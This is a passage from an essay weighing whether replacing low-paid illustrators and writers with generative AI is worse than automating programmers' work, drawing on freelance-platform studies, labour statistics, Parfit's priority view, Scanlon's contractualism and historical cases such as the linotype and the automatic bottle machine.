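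Photographers may have charged more for the jobs that remained, or those who lost most of their work may have left the profession and so dropped out of the survey. Suppose five photographers earn £10,000, £15,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £50,000. The median is £20,000. If the two poorest leave the profession, the median rises to £30,000, although none of the others earns more. Any survey of people still working in a trade can miss the worst losses in this way, and so can the official wage figures.

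Studies that follow the same people over time would help, but they are rare and small. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed the same 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021, before image generators were widely available, to 2025. The painters went from resisting AI to using it for practical reasons, often reluctantly and because their peers did. Four had dropped out by the end, including three who had been professionals at the start.

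Novelists' losses are more often indirect. In the University of Cambridge survey of British novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example through the loss of other work that supported their novels. In 2025, illustrators in other countries seemed less badly affected than those in Britain. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that an international survey of 1,500 illustrators found that their income growth was slowing.

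### Freelance platforms before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can use freelance websites to measure lost work without relying on what artists believe about their clients. Customers post jobs on these sites, freelancers bid for them, and the sites keep dated records. Researchers can compare the records from the months before and after a new AI tool came out.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large global freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared writing and coding jobs, which ChatGPT could plausibly do, with jobs it was less likely to affect, such as office administration and video work. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to the others. The researchers compared the two groups because demand for all freelancers can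 change at once. If writing and video work each started with 1,000 posts, and video posts fell to 900 for unrelated reasons, a relative fall of 21% would leave 711 writing posts. The researchers would attribute only the drop from 900 to 711 to AI.

Freelance job posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after image generators such as Midjourney came out. Writing posts fell most, by about 30%, and software development posts fell by about 21%. Freelance programmers were therefore losing work to AI by the summer of 2023, when most of the public argument was about illustrators. The remaining jobs in the affected categories were more complex and paid better, but more freelancers competed for each one.

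Job posts are only an indirect measure of income. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2024) examined what individual freelancers earned on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than comparable freelancers in other fields. After image generators came out, freelancers who worked with images also had losses. A good track record did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best ones lost the most.

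In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) used finer categories, sorting job posts on another large platform into 116 kinds of skill. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% relative to the earlier trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, which helps programmers who can learn that work much more than translators who can't.

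These studies cover only the early years of generative AI, and the software has improved a lot since then. They also cover only work found through platforms, and a client who disappears from one may have started using ChatGPT or may have hired a favourite freelancer directly. Still, the declines came soon after the releases and were concentrated in work the software could do, which a weak economy alone can't easily explain. This pattern is the best evidence that AI took some work from freelance writers, translators and designers.

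A study of Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their pictures, supports the idea that direct competition matters. Many illustrators there draw characters from established franchises such as Pokémon. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators cut their uploads more when AI-generated pictures had flooded the franchises they drew. The more exposed illustrators also began to draw a wider range of franchises and to avoid the tags most common on AI-generated pictures. But fewer uploads do not necessarily mean fewer sales, and some of these illustrators may simply have lost interest in sharing their work next to so much AI-generated work.

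Studies of creative workers as a whole have found less damage. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* (Makridis, 2026), a summary of research on artists' jobs and earnings, reports no clear short-run collapse in earnings. Makridis thinks employers are reorganising creative work, with more drafts and more output, and that artists may have to work longer hours before their pay changes. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. Adobe, which makes Photoshop and sells its own image generator, calls this "redistribution rather than replacement".

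Adobe has an interest in that conclusion, and six months is a short period. Still, the finding could be true despite the losses on freelance platforms. A company that advertises for a designer with AI skills may want one employee to produce what it used to buy from several freelancers. Adobe's count would include the job advertisement but not the commissions the freelancers lost.

### Which wage levels are most exposed to AI

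Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened factory workers and clerks, so many people expected AI to do the same. Economists usually begin by measuring exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help with or take over. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged the tasks of American occupations one by one. About 80% of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half.

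Higher-paid jobs were generally more exposed. Jobs that depend on writing or programming scored high, and those that depend on physical work scored low. By this measure, programmers and copywriters are much more exposed than cleaners and cooks, who usually earn less.

Records of how people use AI are broadly consistent with this. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic sorted about four million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, by type of work. Computing and mathematics accounted for 37%, and arts, design and media for about 10%. Use was highest in occupations with fairly high wages, such as programming, and lower in both the worst-paid and the very best-paid occupations. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so computing's share across all AI products is probably lower.

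An exposed worker may lose work, or may become more productive and find more of it, because customers often buy more of something when it becomes cheaper. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists and software developers, to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, the pay and hours of workers who used chatbots had not changed noticeably compared with those of workers who did not. The study ended in 2024, before companies used coding agents widely, and it covered employees, who are harder to let go than freelancers.

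### Young programmers and AI-written code

The first convincing evidence of job losses in well-paid occupations was about workers at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 in these records peaked in late 2022 and had fallen by nearly 20% by July 2025, while the number of older developers kept growing.

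The same thing happened in other exposed occupations, including customer service, which pays far less than programming. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, even when the economists compared workers at the same company. Employment of young people in jobs with little exposure, such as health aides, kept rising. The economists suggest that AI can replace a graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than an experienced worker's practical knowledge.

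The decline in young developers has other possible causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates then rose, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive for a time. These explain part of the decline, but the pattern remained when the economists left out technology companies, and it also appeared in occupations unrelated to software.

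*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, reaches a similar result from different data, the employment histories of 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. Companies that adopted generative AI went on to employ fewer junior workers than companies that did not, mostly because they hired fewer rather than because they dismissed more. Freelance illustrators lose work in a similar way when clients stop offering them commissions.

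The share of code that AI writes has grown quickly. *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, by Simone Daniotti and colleagues, estimates that AI wrote about 30% of new functions in the programming language Python by American contributors at the end of 2024. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to tens of millions of changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code. A year later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said it wrote about 90% of the code in much of his company.

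AI could write 90% of the code without leaving 90% of programmers with nothing to do. Amodei said that Anthropic still needed just as many engineers, who now checked the AI's code and wrote the hardest parts. Programmers also still have to decide what to build, and they are responsible when it fails. But in *Programmers and artists share the same fight against generative AI*, a May 2026 essay, Witiko complains that employers increasingly force programmers to use AI and that people who used to enjoy writing code now feel like managers. Witiko thinks the general public understands and even supports the artists' protests, but finds that friends and colleagues outside the industry are mostly indifferent to what is happening to programmers, apart from some sympathy over layoffs.

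Official forecasts are still much better for programmers than for artists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in August 2026 that the number of software developers would grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, an increase of about 175,000. It expects the number of painters, sculptors and illustrators to fall by 3%, or 800 people, and mentions competition from AI-generated illustrations. Ten-year forecasts deserve little confidence while AI is improving this fast. The number of developers could also grow while beginners struggle to find work, if companies keep their senior developers and hire fewer graduates.

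### Whether AI still falls mainly on the lower-paid

The platform data show freelance programmers losing work within months of ChatGPT's release. By 2025 the decline had reached salaried programmers at the start of their careers. In 2022 it was reasonable to think that generative AI would hurt artists and leave programmers alone, because image generators were already producing usable pictures and programmers could not yet hand a day's work to an agent.

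The workers most exposed to generative AI do their jobs at a computer, and many of them earn more than the average. AI does very little of the work of cleaners, cooks and care workers, who earn less than most salaried illustrators. Across the workforce as a whole, then, it does not mainly affect the lower-paid. Among the most exposed workers, however, those without a secure position seem to be harmed first, including freelance translators and illustrators, and programming graduates who have not yet found a job.

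The critics' claim is better supported if they limit it to freelance creative workers. Many of them earn little, the platform studies show that AI reduced demand for their work, and no employer has to pay them when the work stops. An experienced developer usually has a high salary and some savings, and can often move to another kind of software job. A programmer who replaces an illustrator with AI is therefore still likely to be better off than the illustrator, and is less likely to have lost work to AI so far.

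Official pay figures can leave out some of the people who have lost most. *The loom-maker's luddism* is by a programmer who could not find a software job and works as a meat packer. The Bureau's wage survey would count that person as a meat packer, so their loss does not lower the median pay of software developers.

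## Whether it matters how much the displaced worker earns

Freelance illustrators, writers and musicians often earn much less than the programmers who use AI instead of hiring them. This difference makes the programmer's conduct worse only if a loss matters more when it falls on someone with little money. Philosophers and economists have proposed several reasons to think so, and each justifies condemning some users but not others.

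### What a $500 fee is worth to different people

The simplest reason is that money does less good for people who already have plenty of it. An extra $500 might let a poor household pay an overdue electricity bill, while a rich household would hardly notice the money. Economists call this the diminishing marginal value of money. It is a claim about the effects of money, so people can accept it without believing that the interests of the poor deserve extra weight.

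One way to compare how much a sum of money matters to people with different incomes is to assume that the value of an income rises with its logarithm. Equal percentage changes then matter equally, so going from $15,000 to $30,000 improves a person's life as much as going from $65,000 to $130,000. A small gain or loss matters roughly in proportion to its share of the person's yearly income. An illustrator on $30,000 who loses a $500 fee loses about 1.67% of a year's income, while a programmer on $130,000 who saves $500 by using an image generator gains about 0.38%. The loss therefore matters about 4.3 times as much to the illustrator as the saving does to the programmer.

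Now suppose the customer is a self-publishing author who earns $15,000 and needs a book cover. The $500 is 3.33% of the author's income, so it matters twice as much to the author as to the illustrator. By this reasoning, the programmer should hire the illustrator, and the author should keep the money.

The figure of 4.3 assumes that the value of an income rises with its logarithm. If it rose with the square root instead, the fee would mean about twice as much to the illustrator as to the programmer. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of income, the fee would mean about nineteen times as much. The fee matters more to the illustrator under all three assumptions.

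The comparison also assumes that the illustrator finds no other work to fill the time. If the illustrator finds a job worth $385, the remaining loss is $115, which means about as much to the illustrator as $500 does to the programmer. If the replacement job pays more, the programmer's gain is larger than the illustrator's loss. Replacement jobs become harder to find as more customers turn to AI, which makes it more likely that the illustrator loses more than the programmer gains.

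Yearly income is a crude measure of how well off someone is, and the calculation also ignores the programmer's other uses for the $500. The money would be worth about 24 times as much to someone who lives on $1,000 a year as it is to the illustrator. Few people who generate a picture give the saving away, but a programmer who did would do more good, by this measure, than one who hired the illustrator. Money is worth more to people who have less of it, which is a reason to help poor people in general, and buying pictures from illustrators is rarely the best way to do that.

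### Parfit's priority view

The priority view gives special weight to the interests of people who are badly off. Its name comes from Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture on how to share benefits fairly.

Parfit starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit gives the healthy child a well-being of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Moving to the suburb does more good in total. A parent who chooses the city gives more weight to a one-unit gain for the worse-off child than to a five-unit gain for the other.

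Parfit's units measure how much a benefit improves someone's life, so they already allow for the fact that extra money helps people less the more they have. On the priority view, the illustrator's low income therefore matters in two ways. The lost fee does more harm because the illustrator has less money, and a given amount of harm matters more because the illustrator is worse off. If the same harm counted one and a half times as much for the illustrator as for the programmer, the ratio of 4.3 would rise to 6.5. Parfit gives no such number and thinks people have to use their judgement. A large benefit to the well-off could still outweigh a small one to the poor.

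The priority view supports the objection to AI but fits badly with the phrase "punching down". On this view, it matters how badly off the illustrator is, but the gap between illustrator and customer doesn't matter in itself. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which is just as hard whether or not anyone else is lower down. The illustrator's loss is therefore equally bad whether a millionaire or another struggling illustrator causes it. The programmer's high salary matters only because it means the saving does the programmer so little good.

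Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is a problem for people who object to the pay gap itself. Suppose AI cut programmers' pay to the level of illustrators' pay, and nobody gained. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to call this an improvement in one respect, because the gap would be gone, but on the priority view it would not be an improvement in any respect.

Philosophers still disagree about the priority view. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends the idea behind it but argues that the view itself fails. Those who accept it also have to decide what counts as being worse off. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off now from people who are worse off over their whole lives. An art student who lives on $10,000 but will inherit a house is worse off now, but perhaps not over their whole life. Income is still a reasonable guide to how well off a stranger is, because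 people with little income and wealth tend to have a lower quality of life in other ways too, as Arneson points out in *Prioritarianism*.

### Scanlon and the strongest complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether people can justify their actions to everyone those actions affect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong on Scanlon's account if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the strongest objection any single person has to it with the strongest objection any single person has to the alternatives, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one.

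This gives the illustrator a better case than any calculation of total benefit could. Suppose one rule lets everybody use image generators freely, and another requires people who can easily afford an illustrator to hire one for any picture they would have commissioned without a generator. An illustrator could lose most of a $30,000 living under the first rule, while a programmer would lose $500 now and then under the second. The illustrator has the stronger complaint, even if ten thousand programmers would together save millions of dollars under the first rule. The author on $15,000 could reasonably reject a rule that made everyone hire illustrators, but the second rule exempts people who can't easily pay.

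Illustrators can lose work to automation, but they also gain from it. They buy factory-made clothes and machine-printed books, which would cost far more if earlier customers had been obliged to keep paying craftsmen. Scanlon's followers discuss a similar problem about driving. Suppose a careful driver kills a man whose life is easier because people drive. Considered after the accident, the man has a powerful objection to any rule that permits driving, although beforehand he had good reason to accept the small risk in return for the benefits. Most of these philosophers, including Scanlon, now give some weight to what he had reason to accept beforehand. An illustrator deciding in advance might likewise accept a general freedom to use cheaper methods.

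Illustrators can reply that their risk is neither small nor shared equally. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which an Amish farmer who never uses anything modern is killed by debris falling from an aircraft. One reply is that everyone, including the farmer, benefits from living where people may pursue their own goals. That reply is less convincing when the activity threatens a whole trade and the people in that trade know this beforehand. It seems a better answer to someone who loses one commission than to someone who loses a career and gets no help.

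Parfit objected to the ban on adding complaints together. In one of his cases, doctors can give one person, Blue, 40 more years of life, or give 5 more years each to Blue and a million other people, all of whom would otherwise die at 30. Comparing people one at a time favours giving Blue the 40 years, but Parfit thinks that choice is clearly wrong. He suggests letting complaints add up while giving more weight to people who are worse off. The illustrator's complaint would still get extra weight, but the savings of enough customers could outweigh it.

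### Low pay in return for enjoyable work

Some illustrators could have earned more in another job and chose drawing because they love it. They may have willingly accepted a low income in exchange, which would weaken their claim to special concern. Parfit notes that most egalitarians don't object to inequalities that result from people's choices. He also points out that higher pay for unpleasant work may merely compensate people for doing it, leaving nobody better off. Lower pay for pleasant work may likewise leave nobody worse off.

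This is a fair point against the priority view, since a contented illustrator on $30,000 may be better off than an unhappy clerk on $40,000. It is much weaker against the simpler argument about money, because enjoying the work doesn't help the illustrator cover the rent, and an extra $500 still helps the illustrator's household more than the programmer's.

Losing the work is also worse for someone who enjoys it. Suppose an illustrator who earns $30,000 would need $45,000 to be equally content in an office job. If AI pushes them into an office job that pays $35,000, they earn $5,000 more but are still worse off. The more enjoyment makes up for low pay, the more income figures understate what a displaced artist loses.

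It also matters what the illustrator knew when choosing the career. Scanlon thinks people can be responsible for a burden if others gave them a good enough chance to avoid it. In one of his examples, city officials have to move hazardous waste and warn everyone to stay indoors. A resident who climbs over the barriers out of curiosity and suffers lung damage cannot blame the officials. Someone who trained as an illustrator in 2010 had plenty of warning about low pay, but none about software that would produce a usable picture in a minute. Someone who starts training in 2026 has had both warnings, so they have a weaker complaint, at least if they had other realistic options.

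As a rival to the priority view, Arneson describes a view that puts the deserving first, rather than the badly off. Under this rival view, an illustrator who works long hours for little money could have a strong claim even though they chose the job.

### Weavers, typists and glass blowers

Another objection is that workers displaced by earlier technology got much less sympathy. Many professionals who learned to type their own letters saved the cost of a typist, who usually earned less than they did, and few of them thought they had done anything wrong. *AI, computers, and looms*, an essay by a web developer, gives a similar example from a popular social media post. The person who wrote the post did not want robots that make art or help with coding, only one to clean the bathroom, which many people do for a living.

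The developer also compares songs from a 1990s folk album. One is wistful about a closing silk mill, and two are about the horrors of coal mining, although both industries offered hard, badly paid work. The developer suspects that people feel more affection for weaving because it is now a craft done for pleasure. If that is right, illustrators may get more sympathy than cleaners for reasons unrelated to how much either group stands to lose.

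Some educated people did side with workers who lost out to machines. *Victims of the Machine* (1927), an editorial in the American magazine The New Republic, recalls that economists had lectured workers that opposing machinery was short-sighted. But the editorial sided with the displaced craftsmen, called the lack of help for them "a grievance of the first order", and demanded job exchanges and unemployment insurance. It did not ask readers to stop buying machine-made goods, a request roughly equivalent to the one today's critics make of people who use AI.

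Displaced workers suffered much more from some machines than from others. George Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) compared four machines that entered skilled American trades between the 1880s and the 1920s. Barnett, too, counted workers as displaced if they kept a job at lower pay.

| Machine | Hand workers whose output one operator could match | Use of the old skill | Demand for the product | Result for skilled workers |
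|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype, for setting type | 4 | Nearly all of it | Grew, largely because of the machine | Mostly good |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Some | Grew for other reasons | Mostly good |
| Stone-planer, for cutting building stone | Up to 8 | Little | Did not grow | Bad |
| Automatic bottle machine | 18 in its latest form | Almost none | Grew fast for other reasons | Disastrous |

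The linotype let an operator set type from a keyboard. In fifteen New York printing offices, 293 of these machines reduced the number of printers from 1,512 to 968. But newspapers used the cheaper typesetting to print more pages, and after 1897 the growing demand more than replaced the lost work. Employers tried unskilled operators and found that trained printers were much better. The printers' working day fell from about ten hours to eight, while daily pay changed little. Older men did worse, because many could not learn the machine.

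Glass blowers fared worse after the automatic bottle machine went into use in 1904. According to *The Passing of the Glass Blower* (Wheeler, 1911), an article in a socialist magazine, the machine's inventor, M. J. Owens, had worked at the trade and belonged to a glassworkers' union. The machine's attendants, who needed no skill at blowing glass, earned 20 cents an hour in 1906, when a hand blower earned about $7 a day. The number of skilled workers in union bottle factories fell from 9,627 in 1907 to about 4,000 in 1917, even though Americans were buying far more bottles.

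Barnett thought the outcome depended on how quickly a machine arrived, how easily workers could move to other jobs in the trade, how much demand grew, how many workers the machine replaced, and whether it still required their skill. An image generator looks more like the automatic bottle machine than the linotype, because its user doesn't need the displaced worker's skill. People use more pictures when pictures are cheap, but software can make the extra ones too.

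Coding agents have so far been more like the linotype, because companies still want experienced programmers to direct them and check their work. This is a reason to worry more about illustrators than about senior programmers, and it doesn't depend on what either group earns. That reason could disappear within a few years if coding agents need less supervision.

### When the displaced worker was well paid

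Glass blowers were among the best-paid craftsmen of their time, earning three to four times as much as unskilled labourers in 1905. Yet in the ten years after 1907, at least half of the hand blowers fell into unskilled work. Some could not make the kinds of bottle still blown by hand. Others would not move to a town with work because they owned a house or had family ties. A labourer who lost a job to a machine might find another at the same wage, but a blower had no comparable job to go to.

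If AI ends a programmer's career at $130,000 and the programmer's next job pays $40,000, the loss on the logarithmic measure is nearly three times that of an illustrator whose income drops from $30,000 to $20,000. Someone who holds the priority view could still be more concerned about the illustrator, who ends up with half as much money. But the programmer's loss is still substantial. On the same measure, it is about seventy times as large as the illustrator's loss of one $500 fee.

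So the objection is sound when the sums of money are equal, because taking $500 from an illustrator is worse than taking it from a programmer. But taking one commission from an illustrator is no worse than making a programmer unemployable. Critics can fairly answer that a programmer usually has savings to live on while retraining, and that no single customer with a coding agent ends a programmer's career. But an employer could, so an employer who dismisses a well-paid programmer may do more harm than a programmer who generates a picture for a blog.

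### Whether protection keeps people in bad jobs

A duty to keep buying from low-paid workers could also harm them by keeping them in low-paid work. *AI, computers, and looms* mentions the 90,000 people who once worked in the American ice trade, many of them cutting blocks from frozen lakes. Refrigerators ended those jobs, and hardly anyone would want them back. Children worked in silk mills for perhaps a quarter of an adult's wage. If well-off customers had insisted on hand-cut ice and silk from the old mills out of concern for the workers, more people would have spent their lives in those jobs.

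Barnett found that bottle factories went on taking apprentices under an old union agreement while the automatic machine was replacing skilled men. He estimated that changing the apprenticeship rule earlier would have kept a thousand or more men out of a dying craft. Customers who hire illustrators out of sympathy may likewise encourage students to begin a career that will not support them.

This argument works better for newcomers than for people already in the trade. A student can choose another course, but a fifty-year-old illustrator has spent decades on a skill that may be of no use to any other employer. Customers could keep hiring established illustrators without encouraging anyone new to enter the trade. Illustration is also not much like cutting ice, because most people who do it would rather continue.

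The argument also assumes that displaced workers move on to something better. The New Republic doubted this in 1927. American factories employed about 10% fewer people than in 1919, and the magazine asked where those workers had gone. Employment on the railways and in the mines was also falling, and people were leaving the farms. Losing a bad job helps a worker only if a better one is available, or if the worker has enough support to live on until one is.

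### Sarkar's charge of class prejudice

Some writers say that critics of AI are the ones who look down on people. *AI Could Have Written This* (Sarkar, 2025) describes "AI shaming", which includes criticising people for using AI and insulting someone's work by comparing it to AI output. Sarkar argues that educated professionals do this, often without realising it, to keep out people who lack their training but can do similar work with AI.

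Sarkar compares professionals' insistence on the moral value of doing the work oneself to old laws on dress. Henry VIII of England, for example, forbade anyone below the rank of knight to wear crimson or blue velvet. Such laws became useful to the upper classes only when other people could afford fine clothes. Sarkar suggests that professionals likewise began to insist on this value once software allowed others to produce the work.

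Shaming people for using AI can harm those who are badly off. Sarkar cites an experiment by Kadoma and colleagues in which participants were less willing to hire freelancers they suspected of using AI. Participants were also more suspicious of profiles that suggested an East Asian identity than of white Americans' profiles. Liang and colleagues found that AI-detection software wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers, compared with 5% of those by native speakers. A poor freelancer who writes in a second language could therefore lose work without having used AI.

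However, Sarkar's argument does not fully answer the "punching down" objection, because it treats class as a mixture of income, education and occupation. An illustrator may have a degree and a respected occupation and still earn less than a shop manager. Worry about rent explains the illustrator's hostility to AI at least as well as worry about status does. And a programmer who earns $130,000 is hardly an outsider whom illustrators are trying to keep out of professional life.

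Sarkar supports the claim about critics' motives with social theory and a selection of articles and posts, which cannot show how common the motive is. If cleaners and drivers turn out to disapprove of AI art as much as lawyers and academics do, protecting professional status can't be the main explanation. Even a self-interested critic may be right about the harm to illustrators, and Sarkar accepts that the usual arguments against AI may be true. He also warns that people could misuse the charge of class prejudice to dismiss real grievances, and that AI companies can have power over professionals while those professionals look down on others.

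Sarkar's criticism applies best to people who shame poor users, such as the author who earns $15,000 and uses an AI-generated cover. A critic who cares about income should be the least willing to attack that author.

### Clarissou's Marxist criticism

In *Artisanal Intelligence*, Clarissou (2023) criticises the artists' campaign from the left. Marxists distinguish workers, who sell their labour to an employer, from small owners such as shopkeepers, who sell their own products. Clarissou argues that artists have been taught to see themselves as small owners, even when they live on contracts from large companies. When AI threatens them, they therefore demand stronger copyright instead of organising with other workers.

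Clarissou thinks the artists' campaign will backfire, because big companies own the most valuable copyrights and can afford the best lawyers. Clarissou points out that the campaign joined forces with the Copyright Alliance, whose members include Disney and Netflix. Clarissou also denies that artists deserve special protection from losing control over their work, since factory workers lost control over theirs long ago. The Luddites are a better model, in Clarissou's view, because they fought for higher wages and an end to child labour as well as for the quality of cloth.

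Clarissou accepts that artists have a legitimate complaint about losing their livelihoods, so the essay does not defend the programmer who stops hiring them. The income argument applies to small owners as well as workers, because a self-employed illustrator who owns a computer and a drawing tablet and earns $15,000 is as poor as an employee on the same pay. Clarissou and the priority view agree on remedies. If payments for training data went mainly to famous artists, as Clarissou fears, they would do little for the illustrators whose low incomes make the objection persuasive.

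It is less certain that unions would do better. The printers' union insisted that only trained printers run the linotype, and labour leaders credited it with preserving printers' jobs. Barnett was not convinced, because non-union employers also chose printers, who were better at the work. The glass blowers also had a strong union, but it accepted pay cuts in 1909, 1912 and 1914, and Barnett concluded that no union rule could have saved most of their jobs.

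In January 1909 the glass blowers' union began collecting 6% of the earnings of members who still had work, and by August it had paid out $266,000 to help those who did not. An unemployed married man received $7 a week, about what an employed blower earned in a day. Freelance illustrators, who have no common employer and often no steady income, would find it much harder to raise such a fund.

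## Whether creative work has a stronger claim than other work

An unemployment fund like the glass blowers' could replace part of a lost wage, but not the work itself. Some critics of generative AI similarly argue that drawing, writing and playing music are worth doing for their own sake, so an illustrator who loses a job to software loses more than money. If they are right, this loss is real whether the illustrator earns $15,000 or $100,000. Beginners may also lose the simple jobs on which they used to learn, and the public may find it harder to find songs and pictures made by people.

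### What a worker loses besides pay

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog describe four things besides wages that people want from work: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, doing things together with others, and winning recognition. A job can provide one without the rest. In one of their examples, a gravedigger makes an important contribution but has no colleagues or recognition.

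An illustrator displaced by software can still draw, but loses practice time as well as pay. Gheaus and Herzog point out that paid work leaves most people little time for anything that needs years of practice. An illustrator who draws for 30 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, has drawn for 15,000 hours after ten years, while one who takes an office job and draws for five hours each weekend has drawn for about 2,500. The second illustrator may still enjoy drawing, but will probably never become as good.

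Philosophers often discuss this kind of loss as alienation, a term they take from Karl Marx. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, Marx thought that capitalism alienates workers from what they make, from the activity of making it, from their own human nature, and from one another. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) extends the worry to creative work, arguing that when software produces similar texts and images, people may feel displaced from the activities through which they express who they are. Klenk adds that AI could reduce alienation by taking over tedious tasks, so its effect depends largely on which tasks it takes over.

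### Whether AI takes the drudgery or the enjoyable part

In *What do coders do after AI?*, Anil Dash (2026) argues that large language models affect artists and programmers differently. In creative fields, Dash says, they "take away the most soulful human parts of the work" and leave the drudgery, while in coding, they do the reverse. Dash, who has spent a career building tools for programmers, gave this explanation to The New York Times Magazine in March.

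Dash's point about artists fits the experience of illustrators whose clients send them AI-generated pictures to redraw. They no longer invent the picture and only correct the hands. Artists who choose to use AI may have a better experience. Adobe, which sells AI tools, found that creative professionals used them mostly for early ideas and routine finishing work. Almost 85% of those in the United States liked the effect on brainstorming. By contrast, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports that, of 378 professional visual artists surveyed, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through artists' social networks and accept that their survey may have attracted people with complaints.

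Many programmers would dispute what Dash says about coding. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports on interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company, about a year after it began to adopt AI. All ten software engineers described some loss of meaning and of their identity as craftspeople. One said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was". None of the five senior managers spoke of either loss. A software architect, who plans a system's overall design, complained that AI was "taking away all the fun parts", but was pleased to have "a developer in my back pocket".

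Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, mostly professional software engineers, to rate their work with and without AI on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.02 with it for entering a state of deep focus, and from 4.54 to 3.38 for control over the design of the code. Across all the questions, ratings fell by 0.64 points among people with at least five years' experience, but by only 0.10 among the rest, most of whom had programmed without AI for two years or less. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered, but the pattern suggests that complaints may fade as older programmers retire. Programmers who have always used AI can't miss a kind of focus they have never known, but they may still be worse off for lacking it.

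Some programmers say the opposite of what Dash claims. One developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) saw no point in saving an hour or two of writing code, which they liked doing, only to spend it cleaning up the AI's code. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) is more hopeful and concludes that the craft "has changed shape". But one developer in that study grieved for the old state of immersion and compared directing AI agents to air-traffic control.

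Dash writes that programmers who loved making elegant code feel "a real grief", while those who only wanted the finished program may feel liberated. Similarly, an image generator helps a novelist who only wants a cover, but not a painter who loves making covers. Dash also gives reasons unrelated to soul for programmers' milder attitude to AI. They have shared code freely for decades, they are used to tools that write some of it, and few have ever organised as workers.

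Artists seem unusually unwilling to hand over their work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. They favoured automating 46.1% of tasks overall, but only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. One person in that field wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation." Across all occupations, people were somewhat less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed.

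AI may be most likely to affect the tasks that workers enjoy. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks, then used a language model to extend the ratings to about 10,000. The tasks most exposed to AI scored higher than the others for happiness and freedom. They also scored higher for creativity, but the human ratings alone did not support that difference. The loss of enjoyable work therefore seems widespread, and artists may simply feel it more strongly or have noticed it sooner.

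### Art for its own sake and art for a market

In *AI is not the real enemy of artists*, written for The Ethics Centre, Dean (2023) distinguishes amateurs, who make art for fun, from professionals, who make it for money. A few professionals, whom Dean calls purists, can make a living from the art they want to make. The rest mostly work to a client's brief, and much of what they produce is far from what they would make if they did not need the money. Dean, like Crabapple, thinks AI mainly threatens those who work to a brief. Amateurs are fairly safe because they do not need to sell anything.

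Defending artists' jobs by appealing to the value of art works best for the artists who are least at risk. An illustrator who draws four smiling people around a laptop for a corporate stock image does so because such pictures sell, and may never learn who bought it. By Marx's standard, this illustrator was alienated long before image generators existed. If software makes the next such picture, the world loses very little self-expression, though the illustrator may lose the satisfaction of drawing it well.

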